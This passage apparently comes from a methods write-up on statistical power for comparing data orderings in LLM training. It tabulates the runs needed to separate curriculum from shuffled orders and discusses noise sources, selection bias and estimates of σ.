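| Comparison | Gap | Assumed σ | Runs per order | Chance of the wrong winner with one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard and random stages in Curriculum-RLAIF, win rate | 0.07 | 0.02 | 2 | under 1% |
| The same, with more noise | 0.07 | 0.04 | 6 | 11% |
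| Easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy in Curri-DPO, MT-Bench | 0.07 | 0.06 | 12 | 20% |
| Filtering with and without sorting in *Two Minds Better Than One*, RewardBench points | 2.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 24% |

The σ values for the win rates are within the range of the spreads in the Curriculum-RLAIF results. The 0.06 for MT-Bench is an assumption, and if σ were 0.12, the comparison would need 47 runs per order. The last row uses the rough estimate for RewardBench 2, which may not hold for the older benchmark or a smaller model.

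The formula treats σ as known. If researchers estimate it from the same runs, an ordinary t test needs about one more run per order in each row. A small pilot also gives a poor estimate of σ. *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeated a self-training method with different data orders and found a standard deviation of 0.7 points over three runs of one model and 0.3 over six runs of another. An estimate from three runs has an error of about 50%, and the error grows when the formula squares the estimate.

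It also assumes the published gap is the true one. Gaps that attract attention tend to be too large, because researchers are more likely to notice an order when chance has helped it. When Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment on skill orders, the order that had seemed best no longer did. Picking the best run has a similar effect. Malik and colleagues list the top reward model across settings and seeds for each combination of base model and data, which is reasonable for showing what a recipe can achieve. It would be misleading in a comparison of orders, because the best of five runs that differ only by chance is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

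Another assumption is that results vary equally under both orders. A shuffled condition should use a new shuffle in every run, but a fully sorted dataset has only one order, so its runs differ only in other ways. A single shuffle is one of many possible orders. Elgaar and Amiri used one random order as the baseline for most model sizes and ran three seeds only for the two smallest.

The σ in a published result usually combines several sources of noise. For a reward model, these include the shuffle, the starting values of the scoring layer and the choice of test pairs. A win rate also varies with how the policy is trained and how its responses are generated and judged. If researchers train one reward model per order and repeat only the policy training, their σ leaves out the variation between reward models, and the formula underestimates the number of runs needed.

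A larger test set removes only part of the noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a language-model experiment with a sampling error of about 3.4 points on 1,000 test questions. Repeating the training with new seeds, which changed the shuffle and the starting values of the added weights, produced about twice as much variation.

Fixing either the starting weights or the data order does not remove much of the noise between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a small language model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Each figure comes from five runs, so the differences among them mean little, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation. Comparing sorted and shuffled data therefore still requires repeated runs of each, even when they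 share the same starting weights.
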